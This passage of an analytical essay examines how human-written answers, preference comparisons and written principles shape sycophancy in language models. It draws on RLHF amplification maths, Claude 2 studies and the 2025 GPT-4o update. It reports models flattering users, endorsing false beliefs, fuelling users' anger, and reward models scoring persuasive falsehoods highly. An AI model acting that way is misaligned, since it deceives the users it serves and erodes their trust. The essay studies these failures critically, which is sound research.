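Much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which agreeing with the user was justified. The Chatbot Arena votes are the worrying exception, since those users strongly preferred answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, slightly preferred answers that didn't endorse such claims. So the bias seems to depend on who judges and what they are asked to do, and comparisons don't necessarily contain it.

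The study did not train any models on these datasets, though. Even if agreement in a dataset is deserved because most users are right, a reward model might learn the simple rule that agreement is good and apply it to users who are wrong.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. They assume unlimited comparisons, which removes random error and leaves only the preferences that annotators share. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a fraction $p$ of the model's answers endorse it while the rest correct it. In the simplest case, the reward model scores every endorsing answer $\delta$ points above every correcting one. From the exact solution to the RLHF goal, the fraction after training, $p'$, satisfies

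$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

If annotators choose the answer that endorses the false belief 55% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, training then raises the share of the model's answers that endorse the belief from 20% to 65%. If annotators instead choose the correction 60% of the time, the same training cuts that share from 20% to about 0.4%. Random annotator errors only move $\delta$ closer to zero, but an error that annotators share can change its sign.

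Real answers vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a more general result for light training. The effect depends on the average log-odds that an answer endorsing the false belief beats one correcting it. Endorsing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average if people narrowly prefer most of them but overwhelmingly reject a few. The effect also disappears if the model almost never endorses the false belief before training, because there is then little to amplify.

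Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken suggestion or challenge from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of answers. The same procedure made the model less sycophantic on the remaining prompts. Preference fine-tuning can therefore make a model correct users more often on some subjects while flattering them more on others.

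Results from a commercial model are similarly mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that, during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it, and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The reward model was trained on both human and AI judgements, so the increases during reinforcement learning cannot be attributed to human judgements alone.

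### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. That signal had apparently limited the model's flattery. OpenAI also concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

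The new reward probably had the kind of shared error described above. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher quality, trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. If many users press thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, collecting more clicks will not correct the error.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it either. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the company told its testers to focus on tone and style, but did not explicitly tell them to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But users liked the update in A/B tests, which give different users different versions, and this persuaded the company to launch it. The new reward and the A/B tests both relied on what users liked in the short term, so the tests were likely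 to miss the sycophancy that the reward encouraged.

The case is weaker evidence about the comparisons that developers buy from annotators, because a thumbs-up rates one answer on its own and comes from the person whose views the answer may have endorsed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on people's judgments of answers to their own prompts makes models more sycophantic than training on independent judges' ratings, partly because people share the misconceptions in their prompts. Chatbot Arena's users judge answers to their own requests, and their large lean fits the conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in many other ways.

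In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI says it first fine-tunes its models on "a broad set of ideal responses written by humans". Those responses did not protect GPT-4o from a badly chosen reward later in its training. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes in the update.

### What do written answers teach about values?

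Suppose a user says she is about to stop taking a prescribed medicine because she read that it is poisonous. Without mocking her for believing this, an annotator replies that stopping suddenly could be dangerous, explains why, and suggests that she call her doctor or pharmacist today. This answer shows the model in detail how to be honest with a frightened person. The annotator also had time to check the facts and wasn't being flattered while she worked.

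But writers also share habits, such as softening bad news, and training on more of their answers will only make the model copy those habits more exactly. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contributed.

Written answers also tend to record the views of few people. About 40 contractors produced InstructGPT's data, and LIMA's researchers wrote 200 of its 1,000 answers. Contractors follow the developer's instructions, so their answers partly reflect their understanding of the developer's values. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and asks how their workplace affects that data.

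Comparisons often come from the same people who write the instructions, as InstructGPT's did. But judging takes less effort than writing, so a developer can more easily collect comparisons from a large and varied group, as Community Alignment did. Chatbot Arena shows that a larger group isn't always better.

Collecting more opinions also doesn't guarantee that the model will reflect them. Suppose 70% of people favour a blunt style of advice and 30% a gentle one. If they write answers in those proportions, SFT roughly preserves the split. If they judge comparisons instead, the blunt style scores 0.85 points higher. At its optimum, RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ would then multiply the odds of a blunt answer by almost 5,000, and the gentle style would almost disappear. Real training usually stops short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction. On questions where people reasonably differ, written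 answers may preserve the range of views better, even if fewer people contribute them.

A written answer contains no information about how bad the alternatives are, because SFT discourages them all alike. Comparisons can rank other replies, but they measure harm poorly. Nearly everyone would prefer the annotator's reply both to one full of spelling mistakes and to one that could kill the user, so the two pairs would look equally lopsided in the data. Annotators could compare the two bad replies directly, but under Bradley-Terry the gap between their scores would still depend on how consistently people preferred one, not on how much damage the other could do.

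The reason for the answer is usually missing as well. The annotator may have mentioned a doctor because this particular medicine is risky to stop, or because the developer wants every health question referred to a doctor. The two reasons call for different replies when the next user asks about giving up vitamin tablets. Training on that one answer doesn't teach the model which reason applied. A comparison between answers leaves out the reason too. Developers can add varied examples to narrow down the possible reasons, or they can write the reason down.

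### Can people recognise what they cannot describe?

People often find it difficult to write down the reason for a preference, which is the best argument for using comparisons to record values. Few people could list the rules for a tactful letter of condolence, but many could tell which of two letters would hurt the family. Lambert says the basic reason for collecting preference data is that nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from a model, so their choices have to stand in for one.

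However, Sharma and colleagues' simple model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 71.3% accuracy using only 23 named features. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. Much of what the large model learned from comparisons may therefore be expressible in ordinary words.

This doesn't show that people's values can be reduced to 23 features. Inconsistent verdicts limit how well any model can predict these choices, and applying a label such as "more empathetic" takes a lot of judgement, which GPT-4 supplied. Still, the part of the data that can't be described seems smaller than the argument implies, at least for ordinary requests for help.

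A more serious limit is that people can recognise only what they can check. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers endorsing them, choosing the best of 4,096 attempts for each. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between the persuasive falsehood and an answer that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The crowdworkers were judging responses to other people's false beliefs, so flattery alone cannot explain their mistakes.

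The reward model used for Claude 2 had the same weakness. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time. When the reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of its picks on the hardest misconceptions still endorsed the false belief, compared with about 25% for a hypothetical judge that always ranked truthful answers above false ones.

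Wen and colleagues (2024) likewise found that wrong answers can persuade human judges. Later studies by Bharadwaj, Bhattacharjee and Shapira suggest that the problem varies greatly with the subject, the judges and the reward model.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. On this view, a single choice between two answers has to compress everything a person values, and agreement with the user is one of the simple features that survive. The paper is right that more of the same data will not help, but changing the annotators or their instructions may. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted invalid moral claims, which would be hard to explain if comparisons always rewarded agreement.

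### What happens when people write the rules?

A third option is for people to write general principles and for models to apply them. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, which Lambert calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF, turns a written list of principles into both kinds of training data:

1. A model answers a prompt.
2. It criticises its answer against a principle from the list, for example by asking whether the answer is truthful, and then revises it. It can repeat this with other principles.
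3. The developer trains the model on the final versions with SFT.
4. A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and the developer uses these verdicts for RLHF.

People write the principles, and models write and judge the answers. In *deliberative alignment*, a related method from OpenAI, the model learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before it answers.

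*Rubrics* apply the idea to single prompts. Each rubric is a checklist for grading answers to one prompt, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give answers that score well on it. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric's hard rules include having exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include clear writing. Other rubrics give each checklist item a weight and subtract points for common mistakes.

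Models often write these checklists too, because a training set needs so many. According to Lambert, rubric training has meaningfully improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. A rubric for those tasks can list facts that a good answer must contain, but it is less clear how well a checklist can describe tact or fairness.

A small test by Sharma and colleagues suggests that a written rule can make a reward model less biased toward flattery. They took Claude 2's reward model and added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Without further training, the reward model then picked consistently less sycophantic answers. It could already distinguish truth from flattery to some extent, but its training on preference judgments had not made it prioritize truth.

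The main danger is that one model applies the rule to every answer, so any mistake it makes is repeated across the whole dataset. In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose flattering answers about half the time, while three leading models of early 2025, acting as judges, chose them about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaced annotators with one of these judges to avoid human bias would have made the bias toward flattery worse, unless they had given the judge a rule against it.

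The wording of the rule matters as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive-sounding values, including empathy and social harmony, that a screening process had flagged as likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. A model wrote two rubrics for each value, one promoting it and one promoting its opposite. Although nobody had mentioned sycophancy to the model, its rubric for social harmony gave credit to answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

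The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric. The models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for one trained with a neutral judge. The gap between paired rubrics was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. The effect is small, and the team had looked for values likely to produce it. But OpenAI describes a similar worry in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

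An advantage of rubrics is that people can read them. An editor could have found the line about contentious corrections and deleted it in a minute. Finding the same preference in 100,000 comparisons takes a study like Sharma's, and removing it takes new data or a change to the reward.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried such a correction. They rewrote losing answers to add one of the five unwanted features, still labeled them as losers, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. In effect, they turned a rule against the feature into comparisons. The reward models' conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed.

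For flattery, however, conflicts rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the corrected models disliked it much more than people did. The correction went too far if the developer wants to predict what people will choose, but it may have been an improvement if the developer thinks people are too easily flattered. The developer cannot determine from the comparisons which of these aims to adopt.

### Is a principle a human-written instruction?

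A person can write the principle "prefer a truthful answer to an agreeable one" in a few seconds, and a model can apply this principle to a million pairs of answers. Writing one answer or making one comparison affects much less training for the same effort. The success of principles might therefore seem to support the claim that human-written instructions carry the most information about human values.

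But this changes what "instruction" means. The original claim was about prompts, or answers for the model to imitate, whereas a judge uses a principle to choose between answers. Constitutional training uses principles to produce both comparisons and answers, so their success does not show that SFT on written answers is better than preference fine-tuning.

The principle also contains little information by itself. It works only if the model already knows roughly what truthful and agreeable answers look like, which it learns from pretraining on human writing and often from earlier fine-tuning on people's answers and judgments. A base model could do much less with the same principle. As models become more capable, principles may therefore improve them more per word, while depending more heavily on data that people supplied earlier.

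Written rules also concentrate authority, because a group even smaller than InstructGPT's 40 contractors can write the rules that govern how a model treats millions of users. If the developer publishes the rules, outsiders can at least read them and object, which they can rarely do with private preference comparisons.

A fair test would give the same people equal time for each task. In an hour, someone might write ten short answers, judge 120 pairs at 30 seconds each, or draft a page of principles. Researchers could then train a copy of the same model on each kind of data and have independent experts check how each copy responds to users who are wrong. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.
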